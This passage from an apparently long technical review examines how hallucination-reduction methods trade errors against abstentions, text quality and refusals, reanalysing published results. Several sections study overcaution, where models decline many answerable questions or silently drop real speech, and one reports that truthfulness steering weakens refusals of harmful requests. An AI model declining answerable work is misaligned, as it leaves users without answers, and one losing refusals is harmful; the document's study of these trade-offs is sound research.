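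Reading the contributions worked better because the margin discards information. It adds them with equal weight, so contributions of 3 and −2 give the same total as 9 and −8, even if the first pattern is typical of answerable questions and the second of unanswerable ones. Amplification scales the weights of a whole group by one fixed factor, whereas the classifier can learn a separate weight for each component from labelled examples. A weighted sum of the same inputs, without a neural network, improved accuracy by 10.6 points, compared with 12.2 for the full classifier. Most of the gain therefore comes from reading the contributions separately.

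In one case, Llama-3.2-3B was asked an open research question about monitoring people with multiple sclerosis. It answered "yes" with a margin of +7.9. A single feed-forward sublayer contributed +8.3, more than the whole margin. The classifier also took the other contributions into account, estimated a 9 per cent chance that the question was answerable, and abstained.

Part of the improvement may come from threshold tuning, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold on held-out questions but left the margin's at zero. On MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-8B's margin separated the two kinds of question well, with an AUROC of 0.875, but its accuracy was only 62 per cent because zero was the wrong threshold. The margin with a tuned threshold would have been a fairer baseline. The choice of components did matter, since a classifier that read the same number of components from outside the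 circuit was no more accurate than the untuned margin. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads whole hidden states, came within about two points of the circuit classifier on average.

The published precision and recall imply that, on MuSiQue, the classifier reduced false abstentions from about 47 to 19 per cent but increased unsupported answers from about 12 to 26 per cent. The averages don't show this change. On two benchmarks not used in its training, the classifier improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points.

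A more basic limit is that the study scores abstentions by whether the question was answerable, not by whether the model's answer would have been right. Some "false" abstentions will have prevented a wrong answer, and some answers the classifier lets through will be wrong. The ratio of correct to wrong abstentions also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. At the same error rates, if only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the classifier would correctly decline about 76 of them and wrongly decline about 114 of the other 900.

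### When one kind of caution triggers another

Models also abstain for reasons other than missing knowledge. They may ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question or refuse a harmful request. A method that strengthens one kind of abstention could therefore block answers that have nothing to do with hallucination.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should cause the model to abstain. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" became ambiguous when they removed the year. A question about a real novel became unanswerable when they replaced the title with an invented one. A harmful instruction became harmless when they changed its action and object. For each cause of abstention, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 64 pairs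 and added it to or subtracted it from the residual stream.

Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. The model already refused every harmful request, so its abstention there could not rise. For all three causes of abstention, adding the direction also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the network.

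Changing the direction for one cause of abstention can also affect abstention for other causes, but unevenly. Changing the ambiguity direction affected abstention on invented entities but not refusals of harmful requests, whereas changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of abstention. At the layers where steering worked best, the directions for missing knowledge and harm had a cosine similarity of 0.19, on a scale where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Even this small overlap seems to matter. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction, the model stopped abstaining when asked about an invented film character and named a nonexistent actress as having played her.

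That example suggests that weakening refusals in a model that declines too many harmless requests may also make it fabricate more. The evidence is still thin, because the study covers only two small models and its test questions were constructed in the same way as the pairs that produced the directions. Another model judged only whether each response was an abstention, so the results do not show how many correct answers were lost. Researchers had also greatly increased abstention with entity latents, without showing that the added abstentions replaced errors.

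### Gates without access to the model

A developer who can only send prompts can still build a gate. The one in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* combines three signals, each between 0 and 1. *A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree, *P* is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and *C* is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if

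$$S = 1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3}$$

is above 0.55, which is the same as requiring the three signals to add up to at least 1.35.

This gate blocked no answers to ten answerable questions that came with a supporting text. The instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each decline one. The combined system withholds an answer if either the model declines or the gate blocks it, so it made the same mistake. The reported false-abstention rate of 10 per cent therefore reflects a single unanswered question for each model.

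When two supplied sources contradicted each other, the gate let through seven of the ten answers it should have blocked, while the instruction caught all of them. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o usually picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. Signals as low as 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 add up to 1.39, which is just enough to pass.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA and supplied no source text. The gate blocked 98 to 100 per cent of the answers, whichever model had written them, and the study presents this as a reliable minimum level of abstention. But without a text *C* is always zero, so even an answer that all three samples agree on needs a paraphrase overlap of 0.35 to pass. The test also counts every answer as a hallucination, including true ones. It therefore shows only that the gate blocks nearly every answer when there is no source, whether or not the answer is correct.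 The combined system also needs about 22 model calls per question.

Zong and colleagues use only a prompt. In it, they request an answer with a confidence score, state the payoffs and list five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, they use a second prompt to make it guess. From these guesses they can measure how many correct answers the model withheld, which most studies of abstention cannot do. This test is imperfect, since the model may guess correctly without having had good reason to answer.

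The table shows results on PopQA, a question set with many items about obscure people and things. "Permission" means the prompt allows the model to say it does not know. "Confidence ranking" gives the answers with the highest stated confidence until coverage matches I-CALM's.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Risk | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% |
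| GPT-5 mini | Confidence ranking | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Confidence ranking | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Confidence ranking | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 36.1% |
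| Llama-3-8B | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% kept, 19.5% withheld |

The effect of simply permitting models to abstain varied widely by model. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its correct answers and Llama almost all of them, while Gemini withheld about one in six. I-CALM avoided these extremes. Based on the rates for GPT-5 mini with I-CALM, the model withheld about 350 wrong answers and 87 correct ones per 1,000 questions.

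Compared with confidence ranking, the benefit is much less even. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved abstention quality, the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct ones withheld, by an average of 28.7 per cent. This average combines a fall of 8 per cent for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three. For GPT-5 mini, the prompts also fell close to a single curve of risk against abstention. This suggests that changing the prompt mainly moves the model along that curve, which a developer could also do by setting a threshold on the stated confidence.

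However, asking the model for its confidence protected correct answers. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56 to 25 per cent and its abstentions became less accurate.

### How often models abstain on their own

Some models decline so many questions that an extra gate would have little left to remove. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models, none newer than 2025, on questions about entities drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. The table covers seven of the models. Its last column shows how often the overview did not match the entity's description, counting only the questions a model tried to answer.

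| Model | Questions declined | Attempted answers that did not match the entity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.6% |

A model that abstains often can still get many of its remaining answers wrong. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half of the questions and still failed to describe the right entity in about half of its attempts. GPT-5 had almost the same error rate as GPT-5 mini but declined a fifth as many questions, presumably because GPT-5 has more factual knowledge.

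Robertson and colleagues call the highest abstention rates over-abstention, but they did not make the models answer the questions they declined, so nobody knows how many the models could have answered correctly. Out of every 1,000 questions, GPT-5 mini declined about 493 more than GPT-4.1 mini and gave about 177 fewer mismatched answers, so GPT-4.1 mini gave about 316 more matching overviews. This suggests that GPT-5 mini could have answered many of the questions it declined, if its knowledge is at least as broad as the older model's, although a matching overview can still contain false details.

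The scoring rule also affects what counts as too much abstention. Robertson and colleagues award one point for each correct fact, out of three, and one point for abstaining. A model should then answer whenever it expects to get more than one fact right, which means a confidence above a third if it is equally sure of all three. A model that waits until it is 75 per cent sure will look over-cautious on this benchmark, but its threshold would be sensible if a correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned none and a wrong answer lost three.

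### A gate in a speech recogniser

Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses a gate of this kind in ordinary transcription. It can invent sentences when a recording contains only silence or noise. The software processes audio in windows of up to 30 seconds. For each window, it computes the probability of a special "no speech" token and the average log-probability of the tokens it has transcribed. By default, it discards the text if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37 per cent.

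The rule requires both conditions because *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) found that the no-speech probability alone was not reliable enough. If clear speech gets a misleading no-speech probability of 0.7, the rule still keeps it when its average log-probability is −0.5. Faint or heavily accented speech is at greater risk because it could plausibly raise the no-speech probability and lower the average log-probability. If those values are 0.7 and −1.1, the rule drops the whole passage.

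Most recordings consist largely of speech, so a gate that rarely discards speech can still remove more real passages than invented ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 windows contain no speech, and the gate discards 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. It would remove 16 invented passages and about 20 real ones.

It is hard to judge from the published tests how much real speech the rule removes. Radford and colleagues measured its effect by word error rate, which adds together missing, invented and mistaken words. That rate can fall while the amount of lost speech rises, as long as the rule removes more invented words than real ones. A reader of the transcript may not notice the loss either, because the software continues with the next window without marking the gap.

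## Where do the errors go?

When a gate withholds an answer, the user gets no answer in its place. Most methods that lower token scores or change activations let the model keep writing, so other text replaces what they suppress. That text may be the right answer, an abstention or another error.

### Removing a candidate

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.5, other wrong answers 0.4 between them, and the right answer 0.1. If a system bars the first answer, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.5, and softmax rescales them to add up to 1. The other wrong answers now have 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the right answer has 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the model samples its answers, its error rate falls only from 90 to 80 per cent.

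A mild penalty has a smaller effect. Lowering the first answer's logit by 1.1, the limit that ReWEIGH used for LLaVA-1.5-7B, divides its odds by about 3. The probabilities become 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, so the model is wrong 85 per cent of the time.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a wrong answer, 0.1 to the right answer and 0.4 to all other wrong answers combined, and we suppress the first. Under greedy decoding, the result depends on how the other wrong answers share the 0.4. If one of them has all of it, the model outputs that one instead. If ten of them have 0.04 each, the model outputs the right answer. In general, suppressing an answer with probability *b* raises the right answer's probability from *r* to *r*/(1 − *b*). The new probability is above 0.5 only if *r* was above (1 − *b*)/2, which is 0.25 in this example.

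Suppressing a wrong answer adds no knowledge to the model, so it works best when the model already ranks the right answer just behind the wrong one. It raises the probability of each remaining answer, including "I don't know", only in proportion to the probability that answer already had.

### Missing facts and facts the model knows

How often a model can reach the right answer depends on why it made the error. Simhi and colleagues designed their HACK framework to separate errors on facts a model doesn't know from errors on facts it does. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

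Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. The team classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if all six were wrong. They left out the 3 to 5 per cent of questions with mixed results. They then reworded the prompts, for example by adding a polite request for help or an instruction to be accurate, and counted any wrong answer to a known question as an error despite knowledge.

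Missing facts caused most of the errors. With everyday wording on TriviaQA, Llama lacked the fact for about 306 of every 1,000 questions and had the fact but still answered wrongly on about 34. On Natural Questions, the figures were 644 and 33.

Changing the prompt's wording also moved errors from one question to another. When told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Such instructions led to about as many errors as the everyday requests, but often on different questions. Of the known questions that a model got wrong under at least one of two prompt styles, it got only 29 to 47 per cent wrong under both. The team had selected questions that the model always got right with the original prompt. Any new wording could only lower the score, so these errors don't show that asking for accuracy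 is harmful.

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct both kinds of error by steering, with a separate direction for each. They took the 48 attention heads whose outputs best separated right from wrong answers, computed a difference of means for each head and added five times that difference while the model answered. The table gives the results with everyday wording. The fourth column shows the damage done by the direction for known facts, and the last shows that direction's results applied to 1,000 known questions at the models' actual error rates.

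| Dataset and model | Errors corrected, fact missing | Errors corrected, fact known | Right answers spoiled | Corrected / spoiled per 1,000 known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Gemma | 4.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 8 / 11 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 4.9% | 15.8% | 3.0% | 8 / 29 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 6.3% | 18.5% | 2.6% | 9 / 25 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma | 3.9% | 13.4% | 4.2% | 9 / 39 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 5.4% | 19.0% | 6.7% | 20 / 60 |
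| Natural Questions, Mistral | 5.3% | 23.2% | 4.1% | 21 / 37 |

Steering corrected three to five times as large a share of the errors when the model knew the fact as when it did not, which is what the arithmetic above would suggest. Simhi and colleagues describe the damage to right answers as minimal. The percentage is small, but their test sets contained similar numbers of right and wrong answers, whereas right answers far outnumber wrong ones when the model knows the fact. With Llama on Natural Questions, the model starts out right on about 894 of every 1,000 known questions and wrong on 106. Steering would spoil 6.7 per cent of the right answers, losing 60, and correct 19.0 per cent of the wrong ones, gaining 20. The same calculation gives a net loss in all six rows, although the test sets had at most about 200 answers of each kind, so the small gap for Gemma on TriviaQA could be chance.

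Steering cannot have supplied facts that were truly missing, so the 4 to 6 per cent of corrections in that group need another explanation. Some of those questions were probably misclassified. When Simhi and colleagues varied the sampling settings and example questions, the classifications agreed only about 93 per cent of the time. The corrections could still be useful because the group is large. For Llama on Natural Questions, the direction for missing facts would correct up to 35 answers per 1,000 questions and spoil about 6, though the new wording might have corrected some of the 35 without steering.

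Stronger steering corrected more errors, but the share of right answers it spoiled grew proportionally faster. On a small validation set from Natural Questions, doubling the steering strength for Llama raised the share of errors on known facts that were corrected from 13 to 29 per cent, and the share of right answers spoiled from 2 to 10 per cent. A gate that steered only the doubtful answers might avoid much of this damage.

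### From memory errors to source errors

Context-aware decoding reduces one kind of error by making the model rely more on the text it has been given. If that text is false and the model's memory is right, relying more on the text produces an error.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put both cases into one formula:

$$z = \tau\,z_{\text{with}} + (1-\tau)\,z_{\text{without}}$$

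At τ = 0 the model ignores the text, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally with the text. Context-aware decoding uses values above 1, with τ = 1 + *a* in the earlier notation. Suppose a text names Lyon as the capital of France. The text lowers the logit of "Paris" from 6 to 3 and raises the logit of "Lyon" from 1 to 4.

| Value of τ | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | "Paris" |
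| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | "Paris" |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | "Lyon" |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | "Lyon" |

Ordinary decoding already gives the wrong answer, and the subtraction increases that answer's lead from 1 to 7. The logits are invented, but Jiang and colleagues used this question. All four of their models answered "Paris" without a text, but "Lyon" under ordinary decoding when given a text that named Lyon.

To measure the effect, the team asked each model three versions of a question about each fact, without any accompanying text. They kept the facts that the model got right every time ("known") or wrong every time ("unknown"). They then paired each of 400 known facts with a false text, which replaced the right answer with another name or term of the same type, and each of 400 unknown facts with a true text. The table shows how many answers exactly matched the right one. "Adaptive" is the team's own method, Adaptive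 Regime Routing.

| Model | False text: ordinary | False text: context-aware | False text: adaptive | True text: ordinary | True text: context-aware | True text: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 18 | 3 | 133 | 238 | 87 | 300 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 1 | 90 | 365 | 282 | 352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 1 | 63 | 358 | 103 | 343 |
| Llama2-13B | 7 | 2 | 68 | 346 | 264 | 337 |

The false text caused most of the errors. Llama3-8B answered 92 per cent of these questions correctly without the text and only 4.5 per cent with it. Context-aware decoding then removed most of the remaining correct answers, but in this test it could lower accuracy by at most another 4.5 percentage points.

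Many of the losses with true texts are errors in the form of the answer. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B under strong subtraction copied a whole sentence about Sudan from the text, which failed because the test required an exact match with "Sudan". Qwen tended to stop too soon, giving "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming". These answers fail the test without stating a new falsehood, so the table overstates how much the subtraction reduced factual accuracy.

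At each token, the adaptive method compares the model's highest token probability with the text and without it. If the probability is higher with the text, the method sets τ above 1, and otherwise below 1. How far τ is from 1 depends on how much the two distributions differ. When the text was false, this restored 59 to 115 right answers per 400, but at least two thirds of the answers were still wrong. With true texts, three of the four models lost 9 to 15 right answers. On Natural Questions, where the supplied passages are reliable, exact matches fell from 60 to 48 per cent for Qwen but rose from 32 to 36 per cent for Llama3-8B.

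*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) uses a gate that keeps the model's own answer if the model is confident without the supplied text. This protects well-known facts from a misleading source, but it would also preserve a confident misconception when the source is correct. Confidence is not enough to tell whether the model or the text is right, so the best setting depends on how often the supplied texts are false. Researchers therefore need to score cases with correct and misleading texts separately, as *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) did for correct and noisy passages.

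### Errors carried along a text

An error can also reappear later in a longer answer. Suppose a model is writing about a little-known botanist, and a system bars the word "physicist". If the model writes "chemist" instead, it may go on to say that she had a chemistry degree and worked in a chemical laboratory. These claims fit the preceding text, so the model can give them high probabilities even though they are false.

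*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes such chains and reports that a model can recognise the later claims as errors. A likely cause is that models learn from text written by people but, in use, continue their own output, including its mistakes.

With ReWEIGH, captions gained about six new mentions of invented objects for every ten that the method removed. That count doesn't show how many of the new errors followed from a substituted word.

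*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how errors follow one another in long answers by open-weight models. A Claude model with web search checked each claim. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. The ratio of these two probabilities rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest. In the largest model, about 29 per cent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies that about 50 per cent of those that followed an unsupported claim were too.

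Some of this difference may come from the topic, because a model with little knowledge of a topic will make several errors in a row. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but some of it remains because one answer can have easy and difficult parts.

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds for how much the error rate rises within an answer, but not for the error rate itself. On one set of prompts, the estimated error rate at the start of an answer was 63 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. By the end, the rate had risen by 14 per cent of its starting value in the small model and by 153 per cent in the large one, which gives final rates of roughly 72 and 28 per cent. The large model's rise was also bigger in percentage points, at about 17 compared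 with 9.

An intervention gives better evidence that earlier words affect later claims. Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer and compared the probabilities the two gave each candidate token *x*:

$$\delta(x) = \log p_{\text{writer}}(x) - \log p_{\text{stronger}}(x)$$

If the writer gives "chemist" a probability of 0.40 and the stronger model gives it 0.04, the difference δ is log 10, or about 2.3. When the two models disagreed by more than a threshold, the system chose the next token from a modified distribution:

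$$q(x) \propto p_{\text{writer}}(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here μ is the average of δ under the writer's probabilities. The squared term suppresses tokens whose δ is far from μ, and λ sets its strength. Adjusting ν at each step keeps the average at μ. In six models, the best setting reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 per cent. Changing only the words between one unsupported claim and the start of the next claim prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second errors.

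Those connecting words therefore seem to affect whether the next claim is true. But the stronger model's probabilities decide which tokens to suppress, so its knowledge can still enter the answer even though the average disagreement stays the same. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling rather than a method ready for use. A system without a stronger model would have much less information about which words to avoid. The labels also come from an automatic checker, and no human has spot-checked them yet.

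Later errors in a chain are also harder to detect. In four Qwen3 models, unsupported claims that directly followed another had on average 28 to 34 per cent lower semantic entropy than the first in the chain, and there were almost four times as many of them. Their entropy is probably lower because the preceding error makes them look consistent. A gate based on semantic entropy would therefore tend to miss the more common kind of error. If a system blocks a first error and the model replaces it with another, the gate may miss the errors that follow.

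### Fewer falsehoods, fewer refusals

Reducing false statements can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing truthfulness methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX, which learns a "truthful" direction in the model's activations. Both improved scores on TruthfulQA but made the model comply with more harmful requests. Steering along a single direction that the team trained themselves produced the same trade-off. Refusals changed little at low steering strengths, but the model mostly stopped refusing at high ones.

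Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that contribute to both hallucination and refusal, so weakening one affects both behaviours. When they disabled the heads with the most overlap, the model refused less often, which supports their explanation. The explanation also fits Itai and colleagues' finding that weakening a refusal direction could make a model invent an answer. The trade-off may not apply to every target, since silencing H-Neurons seemed to make models slightly less likely to comply with harmful requests.

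The proposed remedy protects refusal while a developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a new task. A sparse autoencoder first separates refusal features from hallucination features in the shared heads. At each training step, the method then removes the part of the update that would change the refusal features:

$$g' = g - \Pi g$$

Here *g* is the original update and Π*g* is its projection onto the directions for refusal. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the model refused harmful requests about as reliably as before. Its score rose from 34.8 to 36.5 per cent on a TruthfulQA measure with one correct option per question.

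This remedy does not fix the steering methods that revealed the problem, because they leave the weights unchanged. A developer could try removing the refusal component from the steering vector in the same way, but would need to test that separately. If steering depends on the shared component, removing it would also remove the benefit.

### Counting what changes

Totals can hide all of these exchanges. For example, two methods could both take a model from 500 right answers, 400 wrong and 100 withheld to 500 right, 250 wrong and 250 withheld, while changing different answers. To detect the exchanges, researchers need to record whether each question's answer was right, wrong or withheld, with and without the method, and count the changes.

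| Change | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to withheld | 150 | 50 |
| Wrong to right | 0 | 100 |
| Right to withheld | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 0 | 120 |

Method A removed 150 errors and changed nothing else. Method B corrected 100 answers, but it also caused 100 false abstentions and replaced 120 errors with new ones. The replaced errors, in the last row, need to be counted separately because a tally of right, wrong and withheld answers would show those 120 as unchanged.

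The changed answers can also be used to test whether a gain or loss is real. In the five-option test in *CONCOR*, visual contrastive decoding corrected 62 errors and introduced 100. If changes in either direction were equally likely, each count would be around 81, with a standard deviation of √162/2, or about 6.4. The observed counts are about three standard deviations from 81, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model samples its answers, researchers should also run the unmodified model twice to see how many answers change without any intervention.

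The categories have to suit the task. On POPE, counting errors separately for present and absent objects would reveal a shift towards answering "yes". For answers based on a source text, researchers need to count errors separately by whether the text is true and whether the model already knew the fact.

In long texts, errors have to be counted claim by claim, because correcting the first sentence may change the claims that follow. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) used GPT-4o to find the first error in each of 500 image descriptions and classify later errors as dependent on it or independent. Applying this procedure with and without suppression would show whether a method prevents the first error or only starts a different chain of errors.

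## What happens to fluency, detail and variety?

A method can reduce false statements and still make the text worse, for example by breaking sentences, leaving out detail or repeating the same phrases. Counts of right and wrong answers don't show this, so researchers also measure text quality, though each of their measures misses some problems.

### Measures of text quality

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$, then

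$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

A text in which every token has a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Garbled text usually scores much higher, but a low score does not guarantee good writing. A model stuck in a loop may give each repeated word a probability of 0.95, which results in a perplexity of 1.05, while an accurate sentence with a rare surname would have a higher perplexity.

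Repetition measures can catch such loops. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, divide the number of distinct two-word sequences by the total number of two-word sequences, do the same for three-word and four-word sequences, and multiply the three results. "The dog ran and the dog ran" has four distinct two-word sequences out of six, four distinct three-word sequences out of five, and four distinct four-word sequences out of four, so it scores 0.67 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.53. A list of random words with no repeats would score the maximum of 1. Short texts also tend to score well because they have less room for repetition.

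Another reason to check length is that halving the length of every answer may halve the number of false claims without making any single claim more reliable.

MMLU and similar tests measure whether a model still has its general knowledge, but they are multiple-choice, so a good score doesn't show that the model can still write a coherent page. Human readers or a judge model can assess the writing directly, but they may rate confident or detailed text more highly without checking whether it is true.

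### Naming fewer objects

The usual measure of hallucination in image captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those that annotators marked in the picture. CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object. Recall is the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions.

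Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a ball, a bench, a bicycle, a backpack and a car, but no people. The last column combines recall with the share of mentions that are correct.

| Caption | CHAIR-I | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog chases a ball past a bench and a bicycle while a person watches." | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 73% |
| "A dog chases a ball past a bench and a bicycle." | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 80% |
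| "A dog chases a ball." | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 50% |

The second and third captions both get a perfect CHAIR score, but the second corrects the error and keeps the detail, while the third leaves detail out. None of these numbers would change if a caption got the dog's colour wrong or placed the ball on the wrong side of the bench.

Jeong and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including OPERA, which controls how the model distributes its attention. The recall figures below are calculated from their F1 and CHAIR-I scores.

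| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 31.6% | 9.6% | 58% |
| VCD | 33.8% | 9.7% | 57% |
| OPERA | 20.2% | 7.0% | 49% |
| DoLa | 23.6% | 16.8% | 47% |
| ReWEIGH | 25.4% | 7.5% | 59% |

OPERA had the lowest share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR-S), but its captions named far fewer of the objects in the pictures. ReWEIGH, which limits its penalty, removed fewer errors than OPERA but lost no recall. DoLa reduced the number of captions with an invented object but increased the share of all object mentions that were invented. A few captions that repeat an invented object many times would produce this pattern, as happened when Jeong and colleagues removed the limit on ReWEIGH's penalty.

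### Subtraction and broken sentences

CHAIR and recall also don't measure how well a caption reads. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Logits* that subtracting logits damages the language itself. In the weakened run, the picture is noisy but the model can still produce grammatical text, so it gives high scores to words such as "the" and "of". Subtracting these scores therefore penalizes words that the sentence needs.

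Under the usual formula, a word with the same score in both runs keeps that score, so the damage comes from other words' scores rising above it. Suppose a caption so far reads "A man rides his bike", and the only candidates for the next word are "on" and "road".

| Token | Clean picture | Noisy picture | Score at *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "road" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

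The road is visible in the picture, so the noise lowers the score of "road". The subtraction reduces the probability of "on" from 82 to 38 per cent, and greedy decoding writes "A man rides his bike road", which is ungrammatical but names only things in the picture. A plausibility cut-off of 0.1 would not prevent this, because "road" was 0.22 times as probable as "on" in the normal run.

Chen and colleagues therefore move the subtraction to the attention layers, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier position. If $A$ is the attention weight of a position with the clean picture and $A'$ its weight with the noisy one, the new weight is

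$$A_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)A - \alpha M A'$$

where *M* is 1 if the noise increased the weight and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2, a position whose weight is 0.30 with the clean picture and 0.10 with the noisy one rises to 0.36. A position with the opposite pattern falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The rest of the network then computes the logits as usual, without subtraction or a cut-off.

The table compares the two methods on captions. CIDEr, like BLEU, measures overlap with human captions, and the last column is a quality score from GPT-5. Higher is better for all three.

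| Model and method | CHAIR-S | Recall | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, sampling | 54.1% | 73.4% | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.920 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD | 51.8% | 76.8% | 0.231 | 0.054 | 0.860 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention | 51.0% | 78.3% | 0.266 | 0.096 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, sampling | 23.2% | 47.2% | 0.387 | 0.158 | 0.958 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD | 22.6% | 48.7% | 0.294 | 0.129 | 0.939 |
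| Qwen3-VL-8B, attention | 20.8% | 49.1% | 0.389 | 0.160 | 0.961 |

VCD lowered all three quality scores in both models, while the attention method kept them at or above the level of ordinary sampling. Extra correct detail could lower the scores by reducing overlap with the human captions, but captions produced with the attention method mentioned even more objects than VCD's, and their scores didn't fall. It is therefore more likely that VCD's scores fell because it made the wording worse.

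It is less clear whether the attention method reduces hallucination more than switching from sampling to greedy decoding would. The method's CHAIR-S was 51.0 per cent, but the baseline it was compared with samples its words. With plain greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 50.0 per cent in Bendre and colleagues' tests and 52.6 per cent in Jeong and colleagues' tests. These comparisons are rough because the tests differ.

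Chen and colleagues also found that VCD moved an average of 65 per cent of the next-token probability to other tokens, while the attention method moved 13 per cent. Part of this gap may reflect the attention method's gentler settings, since their sensitivity tests used strengths of 0.05 to 0.25 for that method and 0.5 to 1.5 for VCD.

The worst failure was on short answers. With VCD, Qwen3-VL-8B produced malformed output, such as endless loops of non-English tokens, on 12.8 per cent of POPE questions and 69.2 per cent of those in MME, another yes/no benchmark. The attention method produced none. Chen and colleagues say this happens because the subtraction pushes the token that ends the reply below the cut-off. However, the cut-off in their formula uses the probabilities from the normal run, which the subtraction does not change. The cause is therefore uncertain, and may be a fault in how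 VCD was adapted to this model.

### Steering and general ability

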